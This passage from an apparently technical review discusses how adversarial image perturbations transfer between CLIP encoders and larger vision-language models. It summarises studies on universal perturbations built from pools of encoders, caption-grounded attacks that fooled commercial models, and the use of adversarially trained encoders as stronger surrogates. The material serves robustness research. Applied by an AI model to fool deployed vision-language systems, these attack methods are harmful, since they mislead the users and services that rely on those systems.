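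ViT-B/32 shows this resistance even though it has non-robust features. A direct attack at 1/255, using two of AutoAttack's components, cut its average accuracy over 16 datasets from 59.9% to 1.7%. A model without non-robust features would have withstood that attack too. ViT-B/32 is very fragile, but its weak directions differ from those of its relatives, much as they do among the members of a diversified ensemble. In the worked example with averaged weak features, it corresponds to a target with a small overlap, not to model C.

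Fu and colleagues found no such resistance among seven ordinary classifiers, including ResNets, VGG-16 and MobileNet. These scored 84–93% on clean images but only 6–15% on images attacked using a different network, so a different architecture alone doesn't protect a model. Among the CLIP versions, too, the ResNets differ more from ViT-B/32 than the other transformer does, but they resisted attacks made using ViT-B/32 less well. The researchers say they can't explain the effect, but they guess that learning from captions instead of a fixed list of labels gives separately trained models more room to differ.

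The effect may be less unusual than it looks. A loss of up to a quarter of clean accuracy is in the same range as the results for deepfake detectors with matching pretraining, where AutoAttack succeeded 12% of the time and CW-EOT about 30%. Plain PGD attacks also tend to overfit the surrogate model. Springer and colleagues fooled CLIP far more often with attacks computed on a ResNet-50 with modest adversarial training than with attacks computed on a standard one.

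Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used many surrogates to overcome the differences between CLIP models. They built a universal perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, from a pool of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders. At each step they updated it using the encoders it fooled least, with some preference for encoders they had rarely tried. The perturbation fooled CLIP encoders outside the pool, and it worked better as the pool grew.

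So some changes affect many CLIP models, even if PGD on one model seldom finds them. The larger budget probably also helped. This fits the view that the models share some but not all of their weaknesses better than the view that they share all or none.

### Larger vision-language models

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, usually have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of features, and a small connecting network translates these for a language model, which writes the answer. Many of these models use a CLIP encoder, so different products may share the same weaknesses. An attacker can run essentially the backbone attack on a public encoder without using the language model.

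Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, point out that most such attacks assume the target's encoder is the same as the surrogate's or very similar. When the encoders differ, the perturbation has to disturb the target's encoder, and that disturbance has to carry through the rest of the model and change the output text. Existing attacks often fail to do this.

Their explanation is that models rely on different parts of an image. They ranked each image's patches by importance to each model and took the top fifth for each. They then measured overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap with SigLIP, a related model, was 0.10 for one CLIP encoder and 0.16 for another. Two random selections would score about 0.11, so the models agreed hardly more than they would by chance.

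This low overlap is weak evidence that the models use different features. The overlap between CLIP-L and LLaVA was also only 0.11, although LLaVA's own vision encoder is a version of CLIP-L. LLaVA's language model may rely on different patches from those that matter most to the encoder alone. A map of important patches also doesn't show which pattern within a patch a model responds to, or whether a small change could reverse it.

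Zhang, Bai and colleagues designed an attack that concentrates on the regions that match a caption of the image. It transferred better than earlier encoder attacks to both open and commercial models. Because it fixes only the average change per pixel, it can change pixels in those regions by more than a uniform budget would allow, which may explain some of the gain.

### Robust encoders

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes two main ways of adversarially training CLIP's image encoder. TeCoA trains the encoder to match attacked images with the captions of their correct classes. FARE trains it to keep its original outputs while resisting attack, so developers can swap it into an existing vision-language model with little loss of quality.

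A robust encoder can be a better surrogate for an attacker than a standard one. *VEAttack* (2025) tested attacks on models that retrieve the caption belonging to an image. Switching the surrogate from standard CLIP to the robust encoder FARE raised the success rate from 16.6% to 35.4% against ALBEF, a separately designed vision-language model, and from 44.1% to 55.2% against a convolutional CLIP. Springer and colleagues and Awad and colleagues also reported gains from robust surrogates for image classifiers. The *VEAttack* results don't establish whether robust surrogates help because they share more features with the target or because their loss is smoother.

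None of these studies compares all four pairings of standard and robust vision-language models under the same attack and perturbation budget, and none repeats the relabelling experiment with perturbations built on CLIP. Without that evidence, nobody can say how much of the transfer between these models comes from useful non-robust features and how much from quirks of a shared encoder.
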